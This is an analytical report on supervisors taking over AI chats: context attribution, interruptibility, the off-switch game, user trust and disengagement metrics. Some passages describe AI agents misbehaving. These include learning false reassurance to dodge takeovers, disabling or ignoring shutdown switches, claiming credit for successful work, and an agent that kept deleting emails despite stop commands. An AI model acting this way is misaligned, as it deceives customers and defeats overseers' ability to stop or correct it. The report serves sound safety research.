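Laboratory experiments give some idea of what happens when software records a supervisor's message as the AI's own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between options such as indie games and blockbusters, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. In one version, they inserted a fake earlier reply in which the model defended the opposite choice, then asked for a final answer.

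When the researchers later asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether someone else had written any of its earlier text, it identified only about 9% of these false replies, though it never attributed its own text to someone else. In another 28% of cases, it returned to its usual choice without identifying the false reply. An AI that would have refused Maria's refund might also go back to refusing it. That is less likely than in the experiment, where the follow-up question prompted the model to reconsider, and a promise with an amount and a date is harder to abandon than a preference about games.

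Writing style mainly affected whether models recognised that they hadn't written a text, while disagreement with the content mainly affected whether they moved away from it. A supervisor who imitates the AI's tone therefore makes a takeover harder for the AI to detect, but doesn't make the AI more likely to keep a promise the supervisor made. In ordinary service, nobody asks the AI which messages it wrote. When the researchers told 14 models only to continue conversations with replaced turns, the models almost never mentioned the replacements, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

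The AI's answer about who solved a problem is also unreliable. In the same study, some models were more likely to attribute programming work to themselves when it had succeeded. So a customer who wants to know whether a person approved a refund needs an answer from the operator's log.

Models can also respond to the difference without reporting it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how widely models spread their predictions over possible next words. Each of five models made its most concentrated predictions when continuing its own replies rather than text by other models. The effect was almost absent in the smallest models tested and strongest in the largest. Replacing an AI's reply with a supervisor's might therefore make the AI's next replies less predictable, although this comparison didn't include text by supervisors.

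### How earlier replies shape later ones

After a hand-back, the transcript also contains the AI's own failed replies. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, used another model to check 729 GPT-5.2 replies from 150 real conversations for cases where something from an earlier reply had spoiled a later one. It flagged 104 replies, or 14%. In the most common kind of case, the AI stuck to its earlier approach after the user had corrected it or given new details. In the refund chat, the AI would tell the customer again that the refund had gone through.

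The researchers then replaced the AI's earlier replies with irrelevant text of the same length. All the flagged problems in the three main categories disappeared, so the length of the conversation had not caused them. In one case, GPT-5.2 mistook the irrelevant text for its own and apologised for it. An AI might likewise apologise for something a supervisor wrote.

Removing the AI's earlier replies can also do harm. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed 2,973 conversations, keeping the user's messages but replacing every earlier AI reply with "Acknowledged". In tasks with a clear right answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It helped most in tasks that required calling software functions and hurt in programming. Some of these reversals were probably due to chance, because repeating a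 change to a single reply three times gave the same kind of result in only 43 of 60 selected cases.

The two most relevant findings on timing seem to disagree, but they measured different outcomes. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) measured whether a behaviour recurred, and reports that behaviour in the previous turn has the strongest influence on the next, with a much weaker influence from two or three turns back. Li and colleagues measured whether the task succeeded, and found almost no relation between how recent a reply was and how much removing it changed the final result. An old mistake can still ruin an answer even if the AI's recent behaviour has improved, so a few good messages from a supervisor don't guarantee that the AI has abandoned its first misunderstanding.

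A selective record is probably safest. The software can keep the customer's and supervisor's messages, label the supervisor's with their name and role, and replace the AI's failed replies with a line such as "The AI said the refund was complete but missed a 55 fee." Huang and colleagues found that one-sentence summaries of earlier replies often worked as well as the full text, or better. The model wrote those summaries itself, so after a takeover the supervisor should check any that it writes.

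An operator who makes a promise during a takeover should record it somewhere more reliable than the chat transcript. In *ProSoftArena* (2026), a test of agents that operate professional software, a person can take over, correct the work and return control, and the agent continues from the corrected workspace. A chat operator can do something similar by entering a promised refund's amount, order, date and status in a database that the AI must check before discussing the refund. To compare the transcript with the database, operators can replay old conversations using each one and count the broken promises and repeated payments.

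### Takeovers as training data

An operator can train an AI on takeovers by having it copy what the supervisor did or by lowering its score for whatever led to the takeover. Copying is the older approach and has mostly been used in robotics. A robot that learns only from expert demonstrations gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. A method called DAgger addresses this by asking an expert what to do in the situations the robot gets into. A later version, HG-DAgger, lets the supervisor decide when to take over, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026).

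In a chat, the AI would learn to produce the supervisor's reply from the preceding conversation. But Maria found the fee by looking up the order. An AI trained only on her messages may learn to announce a missing fee without checking for one, so the training data must also include her lookups.

The operator also has to choose where the correction starts. *InT* (2026) studied this with language models that solved reasoning problems and proposed corrections to their own work. The best training examples included the steps before the correction and ended with the correction itself. The researchers also discarded corrections that never led to a right answer. For the refund chat, this suggests putting the correction at the AI's first unhelpful reply, an apology, instead of at the later point where the worker took over.

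Some methods also learn from the moments when nobody steps in, as *MILE* (2025) describes. This makes sense if the supervisor was watching and approved. But a supervisor with three chats open may have been reading another one, and the AI would then learn that its mistake was acceptable.

*ReIL* (Parnichkun, Dailey and Yamashita, 2022) reports that copying methods such as HG-DAgger also tend to make a robot perform worse over time. It combines copying with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from scores. *RLIF* (2023) scores the agent only by interventions, giving it a negative reward wherever a person steps in. The person's correction can be poor, as long as their choice of when to step in is informative.

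*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents and uses each intervention to locate the computation that went wrong. It found that an agent's decision to ask a question may not match its internal estimate of whether the request is ambiguous. The agent may then keep asking needless questions even after its understanding improves. A rule-based program produced the interventions and people checked its verdicts, so the method still needs to be tested on real takeovers.

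*Evidence-in-the-Loop* provides the closest evidence from a deployed customer service agent. The agent's developers replay conversations, and people and an AI review the failures together. Some failures become preference pairs, each with a better and a worse decision for the same case. Training on these pairs raised the share of test sessions the model answered correctly from 86.5% to 90.5%. The test set had 200 sessions, so the gain was at most eight sessions. Ordinary code still enforces the rules on handing over to a person, which limits how far training can change them. The failures came from a general review, not specifically from takeovers, so the result supports learning from corrected mistakes more than learning from interventions.

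### How a score can teach the wrong lesson

Penalizing an AI for takeovers can teach it to avoid whatever triggers them. Suppose 100 customers receive refunds that are too small, and a monitor calls in a supervisor whenever a customer complains a second time. The supervisors resolve every case they get. The operator subtracts one point from the AI's score for each takeover, and may also add a point for each customer who gets the missing money from either the AI or a supervisor.

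| What the AI does | Takeovers | Customers helped | Score, penalty only | Score, penalty and help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the standard answer | 40 | 40 | −40 | 0 |
| Falsely says a team is looking into it | 10 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Looks for the missing fee | 20 | 100 | −20 | 80 |

With the penalty alone, the false reassurance scores best. It cuts takeovers from 40 to 10, but 30 fewer customers get their money. If the AI also earns a point for each customer it helps, looking for the fee scores best by a wide margin.

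That works only if the operator can tell who got help. If it counts every chat that ends quietly as a success, all three approaches earn 100 points before the penalty, and false reassurance again scores highest, with 90 points to 80. The operator needs a measure that the AI's wording can't easily influence, such as whether the money arrived.

Rewarding transfers produces the opposite fault. In the earlier example, a takeover had a cost of 4, an error had a cost of 40 and the threshold was 0.90. An AI with a 95% chance of being right should carry on, because the average cost of doing so is only 2. If the operator adds a bonus of 3 for each transfer, a takeover appears to cost only 1. This raises the threshold to 0.975, so the AI transfers the customer. If training also favours short chats, the AI does best by transferring the customer in its first message, before asking for an order number.

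Scoring every takeover as zero doesn't avoid the problem. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) points out that if a shutdown counts as zero, an agent can gain by preventing it when it expects a positive score otherwise, or by causing it when it expects a negative one. This arithmetic doesn't show how often deployed chat agents learn such habits. An operator can look for them by checking whether more problems get solved as takeovers fall, and whether transfers are happening earlier in the kinds of conversations the AI used to finish correctly.

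### Safely interruptible agents

Orseau and Armstrong asked in *Safely Interruptible Agents* how an agent could keep learning its task without learning to avoid or seek interruptions. In their example, a robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for bringing a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. The average reward for going outside is therefore 0.5, and the robot learns to stay in, although its designers consider the outside work more important.

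"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's behaviour, separate from the task the agent is learning. It defines an agent as safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, the agent learns to act in the way that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it learns. Q-learning, a standard method, values an action by its reward plus the value of the best action available next, even if the agent doesn't take that next action. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, even if a person forces it. In the warehouse example, ignoring the usual discount for later rewards, Q-learning values going outside at 1, while Sarsa values it at 0.5 because it averages in the shutdowns. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible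 and Sarsa is not. They also proved that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. When a person interrupts, the modified version updates its estimate with an action it would have chosen itself.

The proofs for these two methods assume a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every situation infinitely often. Interruptions must not prevent that exploration, so the chance that an interruption signal works can't start at 100% and only approaches it over time. That would be unacceptable for an emergency stop. The reward must also describe the task correctly, because a safely interruptible agent will still learn to give false reassurance if the reward favours it.

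Language models don't fit these conditions well. A conversation can develop in too many ways for an agent to try them all, and developers commonly train chat models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the model's behaviour directly according to its scores. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds*, these methods are not safely interruptible, though a simple change sometimes makes them so. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting every interrupted conversation from the training data is likely to introduce another bias. In a service chat, deleting them would remove many of the cases the AI most needs to learn from.

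The robot in the rain example also did nothing wrong, whereas a supervisor usually takes over because the AI made a mistake. An AI that learned nothing from such a takeover would keep making the same mistake. Operators can have reviewers identify the mistake and then train the AI on it, without attaching a reward or penalty to the takeover itself. Takeovers for outside reasons, such as a random audit or a customer's legal right to speak to a person, should not affect the AI's reward.

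### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether an agent that already knows how to plan would let a person stop it. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to decide. It aims to do what is best for the person but, unlike the person, is unsure what that is.

Suppose an AI considering whether to cancel an order estimates a 70% chance that cancelling is worth 10 to the customer and a 30% chance that it leaves them 20 worse off. Cancelling at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Waiting for a person who always decides correctly is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, because that person lets the AI cancel only when it helps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse when the person decides perfectly, and is strictly better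 whenever the AI thinks the action could either help or harm.

People make mistakes, so whether the AI should wait depends on how often the person is wrong and how confident the AI is. In a simple version where the person decides wrongly with probability e in either case, waiting is worth 7 − 13e, and the AI should wait unless e is above about 46%. If the AI is instead 99% sure that the cancellation will help, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it should act alone even if the person is wrong only 2% of the time. That is reasonable if the 99% is accurate, but if the true figure is 70%, the AI skips a check that it badly needs.

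Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed, more realistically, that people make more mistakes when less is at stake, and found the same tension between the AI's uncertainty and the person's fallibility. Making the AI artificially unsure is a poor remedy because it makes the AI less useful. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that a mistake in the AI's model of what people value can be worse than overconfidence. For example, an agent with the sign of a reward reversed may ignore a shutdown command.

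The game also assumes that asking is free. In the cancellation example, waiting for a perfect supervisor gains 6 when the AI is 70% sure but only 0.2 when it is 99% sure, so even a small staffing cost would make acting the better choice at 99%. The game also assumes that the AI can learn what the person wants only from their decision. If the AI had another source of information, it might do better by disabling the switch, finding out more and then deciding for itself.

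Supervisors often know less than the AI about the conversation, which breaks another assumption. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that deletes files. The user knows which of two operating systems is running, and the assistant knows which of the two the deletion code suits. Each combination is equally likely:

| User's system | Older code | Newer code |
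|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. So even when the user is perfectly rational, the best plan sometimes involves acting without asking them.

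Garber and colleagues found that giving the person a little more information sometimes made the AI defer less, though it never made the expected result worse. But when the person knows everything the AI knows, always deferring is among the AI's best plans. This is another reason to give supervisors the full transcript and action log along with any summary.

The AI may also lack information that the supervisor has. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together ensure this kind of agent shuts down when it should. One is that the agent knows what the person has observed. That condition fails when a supervisor checks the order in a separate system that the AI can't see. An AI that reasoned like the agent in the game could then mistake a justified stop for an error.

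In a service chat, the person who can stop the AI is also usually not the one whose interests are at stake. Maria can stop a cancellation, but only the customer knows for certain whether they want it. Current language models don't explicitly calculate what either of them wants, and they vary widely in how readily they escalate, so the game is more useful for designing agents than for predicting what a particular chatbot will do.

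Operators don't have to rely on the AI's judgement to stop it, since a software check on who is in charge works whatever the AI has calculated. The game's lesson about overconfidence applies more to takeovers that the AI has to request, because no supervisor will be watching most conversations and an overconfident AI has no reason to ask for one.

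## What takeovers do to trust and reliance

A takeover can change what users think of the AI and how much they rely on it, though not always together. Telling users that a person can step in may also affect those whose conversations never need it. Most of the evidence comes from related cases: labels on advice, simulated cars, chatbots that fail with nobody to step in, and programmers who supervise their own software agents.

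### Knowing that a person is in the background

People can trust an AI's advice more when they believe a specialist is supervising it. *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients' Trust* reports an online experiment with an app that assesses the risk of skin cancer. Supervision by a remote dermatologist raised trust, which in turn raised people's stated intention to follow the advice. The effect was strongest for high-risk results and for people who were already concerned.

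A vaguer label, such as "human + AI", may not earn more trust than "AI" alone. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people rated medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or "human + AI". They rated the advice labelled as human more reliable by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, and saw no difference between the other two. A second study produced the same pattern.

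The two results may conflict because the app described a specialist checking the AI, while "human + AI" doesn't specify who checked whom. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment on how source labels affect people's judgement of flawed arguments, suggests that such details matter. Average trust was 3.39 for the label "Human+AI", 3.06 for "AI+Human" and 2.93 for "AI", though the uncertainty ranges for the last two overlapped heavily. A monitored chat, in which the AI writes and a person may correct it, seems closer to "AI+Human" than to "Human+AI".

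These labels all attribute the advice at least partly to a person. An up-front notice states only that a person may step in. The call centre experiments by Kagan and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of such a notice. Participants chose the chatbot more often when the wait for a person after a failure was shorter. But they had no real answers to verify, so the experiments don't show whether having a person as backup also makes people check less.

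A label can raise trust without making the advice any better. Following the app's advice more closely helps patients if the dermatologist corrects its mistakes, but if the dermatologist approves whatever it produces, the label makes patients more likely to act on its errors.

### Trust after a takeover request or a malfunction

Driving research gives the clearest view of a takeover's immediate effect on trust, because it has measured trust just before and just after one. In *The More You Know*, Kraus et al. (2019) put 31 people in a simulator at Ulm University in Germany. The simulated car drove itself on a motorway and overtook other vehicles while the driver played Tetris on a tablet. Participants rated their trust in the car from 1 to 7 at 12 points in the session.

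Everyone experienced two takeover requests, in which the car reached a limit of its design and handed control to the driver. A random group of 16 also experienced a malfunction between the two requests. The car gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. The driver then drove manually for a short time.

A second experiment, with 47 people, left out the takeover requests and tested whether an explanation beforehand would reduce the effect of a malfunction. Some participants learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and trigger an emergency stop, and they practised one such stop. The others heard only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions.

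The table shows average trust around each event. The figures for takeover requests combine both groups in the first experiment, weighted by size.

| Event | Drivers | Just before | Just after | After more automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First takeover request | 31 | 5.52 | 5.28 | 5.52 |
| Malfunction, first experiment | 16 | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Second takeover request | 31 | 5.86 | 5.47 | 5.27 |
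| Malfunction without explanation, second experiment | 11 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Malfunction with explanation, second experiment | 12 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

The first takeover request lowered trust by about a quarter of a point, but trust had recovered by the next overtaking manoeuvre. In the first experiment, the malfunction lowered trust by 0.63 points. Trust also fell by 0.11 points in the group without a malfunction at the same stage, when both groups answered a longer version of the questionnaire, so a better estimate of the malfunction's effect is about half a point.

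Trust kept falling after the second request. Kraus et al. found this surprising and left open whether repeated requests do lasting harm, but the evidence for lasting harm is weak. The last measurement also used the longer questionnaire, and there was no comparison group without a second request, so the questionnaire could partly explain why trust didn't recover. Trust also ended higher than just before the main drive (5.27 versus 4.96), and both measurements used the longer questionnaire.

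It is unclear whether the quick recovery of trust after the malfunction was good. By the end of the main drive, drivers whose car had broken down trusted it about as much as the other drivers trusted theirs. If trust should match performance, the drivers who experienced the malfunction should perhaps have stayed a little more cautious. But the car had stopped safely, so they could reasonably have concluded that its malfunctions were not dangerous. A study of 31 people could also easily miss a small lasting difference.

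Explaining the malfunction beforehand nearly removed the drop, and it didn't measurably lower trust before the drive. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the groups were tiny and the researchers tested each group's drop separately instead of testing whether the two drops differed. The informed drivers had practice as well as an explanation, but the explanation probably mattered more, because trust still fell in the first experiment, where everyone had practised a malfunction without being told why it happened.

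A chat operator could try something similar by having the AI state a specific limit at the start: "I can look up your refund, but I can't always tell why an amount is wrong, and staff can." The driving results may not apply to chat, because the explanation there concerned a malfunction and the driver was the one who took over. A chat user only waits during a takeover, and then compares the AI with the supervisor who replaced it.

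### When a chatbot fails and nobody takes over

Følstad, Law and van As (2024), in *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot*, studied failure in a setting much closer to a service chat, although no person stepped in. They asked 257 people in the UK to complete three tasks with an invented bank's chatbot. Half had routine tasks, such as asking about loan rates, and the others had more serious ones, such as reporting an unknown transaction.

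For three quarters of the participants, the chatbot broke down on the first, second or third task. It misunderstood the request, asked for a rewording, and then said it couldn't help. Participants used 7-point scales to rate their trust in the chatbot's help with each task as they went, and their overall trust in it at the end.

Trust in the chatbot's help with the failed task dropped almost to the bottom of the scale, to between 1.0 and 1.2. On the next task, which the chatbot handled properly, trust returned to between 5.0 and 6.1. Overall trust in the chatbot recovered less, and it was lower when the breakdown came later.

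| Breakdown | Overall trust, serious tasks | Overall trust, routine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| First task | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Second task | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Third task | 3.3 | 3.7 |

Participants therefore judged each answer largely on its merits, but the failure still affected their overall opinion. A breakdown on the first task left overall trust 0.8 to 0.9 points lower, even after two later successes. The effect of order may be mostly recency, because participants whose third task failed gave their overall rating moments later. The gap between early and late failures might have been smaller if Følstad and colleagues had asked again after a week.

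If late events count most, users should think less of the AI after an announced takeover that ends the case than after a silent one. The last thing they see the AI do in an announced takeover is fail, whereas in a silent one they credit it with the supervisor's success. Handing the conversation back to the AI for an easy final step could also improve the user's opinion of it, but would not show the user whether it can now handle the problem it failed on. These predictions come from an experiment without takeovers, and researchers could test them by adding human takeovers to the same design.

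One task in the experiment did involve a promise of human help. When participants reported an unknown payment from their account, the working version of the chatbot replied that a representative would look into it and get back to them. Among people with serious tasks and no breakdown, trust was 4.46 for this task, compared with 5.90 for the task before it and 5.58 for the one after. Følstad and colleagues suggest that participants saw this task as more complex, personal and risky than the others. Passing the case on may also have lowered trust, since the chatbot had not yet solved the problem.

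The importance of the tasks made no clear difference to overall trust, but this is weak evidence about real services because none of the participants' own money was at stake. The failure in the study was also obvious. A modern AI agent may give a fluent wrong answer, and users who don't notice the mistake have no reason to trust it less.

Trust can also fall when an agent does its job well but goes further than the user wanted. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students delegate five tasks to OpenClaw, an AI agent that can edit files and send email. Average trust was between 3.80 and 3.95 out of 5 for four of the tasks, but 3.10 for the fifth, in which the agent emailed a professor without showing the message first. The students' wish to approve actions beforehand was 4.65 for that task, compared with at most 2.85 for the others.

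The task with the highest stakes was checking which file to submit for a grade, not sending the email. Students trusted the agent with the file check almost as much as with planning a schedule, since they could look at its answer before submitting. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students objected to an action that reached someone else and couldn't be undone. One student had told the agent to send the email and still expected it to ask first. Students also rated the email task as the least successful, so quality may explain some of the drop in trust. The study covered a single session with no takeover, but it gives operators a reason to bring in a person before an irreversible action rather than after, even if the AI is likely to get it right.

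### Why lower trust can be a good result

Suppose a customer asks an AI agent 60 questions about deliveries and 40 about refund amounts over a year. The AI answers 95% of the delivery questions correctly, but only half of the refund questions. A supervisor is right 95% of the time on both. With the earlier costs of 4 for a takeover and 40 for an error, the supervisor should take over when the AI's chance of being right is below the threshold of 0.85. The AI should therefore answer the delivery questions and leave the refund questions to the supervisor.

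At first the customer accepts all of the AI's answers and rates their trust at 6 out of 7. Then a supervisor takes over a refund question and explains that the AI can't see service fees. The table shows four ways the customer might behave afterward, with invented trust scores.

| What the customer does | Trust | Questions taken to a person | Wrong answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every AI answer | 6 | 0 | 23 | 920 |
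| Takes refund questions to a person | 5 | 40 | 5 | 360 |
| Takes a random half of all questions to a person | 5 | 50 | 14 | 760 |
| Takes every question to a person | 2 | 100 | 5 | 600 |

In the second row, trust has fallen by a point and the customer gets 18 fewer wrong answers, because they now rely on the AI where it is accurate and avoid it where it isn't. In the third row, trust has fallen by the same amount, but the customer has only become more suspicious of the AI in general, and 14 wrong answers remain. A trust questionnaire would not distinguish between the two customers. To tell them apart, an operator would have to ask how much they trust the AI on each type of question, or look at which questions they take to a person.

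The fourth customer gets no more wrong answers than the second but takes up much more staff time. Operators worry about this outcome when trust falls. It can happen if a supervisor fixes a problem without explaining which part the AI got wrong, because the customer then knows only that the AI failed and the supervisor didn't.

Trust can also rise while reliance gets worse. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people used different aids to judge whether AI-generated answers were correct. With an AI-written explanation, they trusted the AI more and accepted more of its answers than with the source document alone, but they were worse at detecting its errors. Another aid, called TopK, lowered acceptance and tended to make people rely on the AI too little. An operator that chose among these aids by trust scores alone would pick the one that left people worst at detecting errors.

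### What users do with more experience

The best data on long-term use come from programmers, who, unlike chat users, interrupt the AI themselves. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that as Claude Code users gain experience, they approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt the AI more often.

An agent that works without pausing has more time to go wrong within a turn, which may explain some of the extra interruptions. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the shift towards automatic approval may reflect users changing a default setting they disliked. The most experienced users are also those who kept using the product, so the figures don't show what happened to people who had a bad experience and left.

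Interruptions can also become rarer as an agent improves. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude Code also stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. A low interruption rate can therefore mean that the agent asks for help at the right time, that it rarely needs help, or that nobody is watching.

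Other evidence suggests that people watch less carefully over time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in a study of 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects, and the company was using the results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. That check became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, so the February figures on approval describe an earlier version of the product.

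Users may have sensible reasons to check less. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI, and repeated success made further checks seem less worthwhile. One asked an agent to build something, looked at a few functions and continued without reading the rest of the code. Some participants deliberately checked less, but others didn't notice they had stopped checking properly. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 40.2% of the software practitioners surveyed said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

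Hearing about failures doesn't reliably reverse the trend. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that those who knew of security or privacy problems were more likely than others to approve actions without a close look. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, which would produce this pattern even if knowing about incidents makes each person a little more careful.

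Customers of a chat service learn from a takeover that a person is available, which programmers don't learn from interrupting their own tools. Someone who got their money back only after a supervisor arrived has good reason to ask for one immediately next time. Asking immediately saves effort if the next question is also about a refund amount, but wastes staff time if it is about a delivery date. In the telecoms experiment, mentioning human colleagues at the start made customers more likely to ask for one, even before any takeover.

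Customers may also change their behaviour without asking for a person. In the debt collection experiment, borrowers whom an AI had called first remained more likely to miss payments months after people had taken over. The researchers measured payments, not trust, so the borrowers may have concluded that the lender wasn't serious rather than lost confidence in the AI. An operator that randomises the timing of takeovers could track whether the same customers come back and, over their next few contacts, whether they try the AI first and how soon they ask for a person.

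### The person as a safety net

Users who believe that staff are watching may stop checking the AI's answers themselves. This safety-net effect is plausible, but the studies described so far support it only indirectly. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. They may have felt that reviewing the code made it unnecessary to check the actions closely, or they may have found permission requests tedious. Reviewing the finished code can't undo a command that has already deleted a file.

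Even a small effect of this kind could cancel out much of what supervisors achieve. Suppose an AI gives 100 wrong answers, and users who check for themselves catch half of them, so 50 do harm. Supervisors then catch 60 of the 100. If users still catch half of the remaining 40, only 20 do harm. If users stop checking, all 40 do harm, and two thirds of the supervisors' benefit is lost. If supervisors catch only 40 errors and users stop checking, 60 do harm, which is worse than having no supervisors.

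The effect is harmless only when supervisors catch at least as many errors as users would have. They are most likely to do so when users can't recognise the problem, such as a wrong dose in medical advice, and least likely when the error concerns facts that users know better than anyone else. The customer who was 55 short knew what they had paid, but a supervisor with three chats open might have read the AI's answer and seen nothing wrong.

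Relying on a person to take over is also dangerous when the handover fails. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 reported incidents. One category covers cases where trying to stop an AI or transfer control to a person didn't restore human control. In one case, an agent began deleting the emails in a user's inbox and continued despite repeated commands to stop. The collection shows that such failures happen but not how often, because it contains only reported incidents.

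The same collection includes a fatal crash in which the driver was supposed to step in if Tesla's Autopilot failed. After months of routine use, he had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of a 37-minute trip. In a chat, the user may relax in the same way because a supervisor is there, and the supervisor may relax because the AI is usually right and the user hasn't complained.

Operators can reduce this risk by describing accurately what their staff do. "Staff may read this chat" is accurate if supervisors read chats occasionally. Operators should say "Our team checks every answer" only if someone reads each answer before the user acts on it. The AI can also ask about facts that only the user can confirm, for example, "I have your payment as 653 and your refund as 598. Does that match your records?"

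## Counting takeovers and what the count means

An operator that wants to know how well its takeovers work will probably start by counting them. California kept a similar count for self-driving cars for more than a decade, but stopped in 2026 after companies, analysts and finally the state concluded that the count was a poor guide to safety.

### California's disengagement reports

In automated driving tests, a disengagement is a switch from automated to human driving. From 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing on public roads to report disengagements every year. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined these as cases where the technology failed or where safety required the test driver to take control immediately. For each one, companies had to give the type of road, who or what initiated the switch,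 and the cause, in language a non-technical person could understand. They also had to report each vehicle's monthly miles in automated mode.

The press ranked companies by miles driven per disengagement. Claims Journal (2020) called the published data the only standardised measure of the technology available to the US public, although the companies were already questioning its value.

The table shows figures for four companies by reporting year, which runs from December to November. The 2016 to 2018 figures come from The Robot Report and Waymo (2019), and the 2020 figures come from Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021). The 2021 figures are rounded and come from Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *California DMV Stats Reveal Autonomous Driving Safety Efforts* and *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, a 4brad post by the self-driving car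 commentator Brad Templeton. Later figures come from The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) and *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a summary by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog.

| Company | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|
| Waymo | 5,128 (2016), 5,595 (2017), 11,017 (2018), 29,945 (2020), about 8,000 (2021), 17,311 (2023), 19,234 (2025) |
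| Cruise | 28,520 (2020), about 40,000 (2021), no disengagements reported (2023) |
| Zoox | 177,602 (2023), 60,682 (2025) |
| Nuro | 2,044 (2024), 646 (2025) |

When the DMV announced the 2025 figures in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), it warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies. The reports also left out vehicles in commercial service. Waymo reported 3.3 million test miles for 2025, but it drove 61.5 million miles in all between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

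New regulations took effect on 28 April 2026 and ended disengagement reporting. Companies now report:

- system failures that lead a test driver to take over
- immobilisations, in which a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it
- hard braking during tests on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more
- collisions, miles driven, and notices from police about traffic violations

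Under the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reports on testing start on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports on vehicles in commercial service are due by 30 September.

In its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the DMV explained that disengagements often happen for routine or discretionary reasons that don't indicate a failure. Manufacturers had lobbied for the change and benefit from reporting fewer events, but independent critics had made the same point for years. Under the new rules, a company still has to judge whether its driver reacted to a malfunction or was only being careful, though it has less room to argue about a car stuck in a traffic lane.

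### Why the number misled

Companies classified the same events differently. They had to report disengagements required for safety, but 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* notes that they could differ on what "required" meant. If a driver grabs the wheel and a later simulation shows that the car would have coped, some companies might report it and others might not, according to The Robot Report. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, says in Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* that drivers also sometimes took over as a courtesy to other road users, or because they felt an urge to grab the wheel in a situation the car could have handled.

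Most of these events were harmless. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes an early analysis that found one accident for every 178 disengagements.

A company could also improve its figure by choosing easier roads. Vogt complained that companies avoided urban areas with cyclists and pedestrians, and limited the manoeuvres their cars attempted, to keep disengagements down. Cruise tested in San Francisco, so Vogt had a commercial reason to say this, but any company that wanted a good ranking did have an incentive to make its tests easier.

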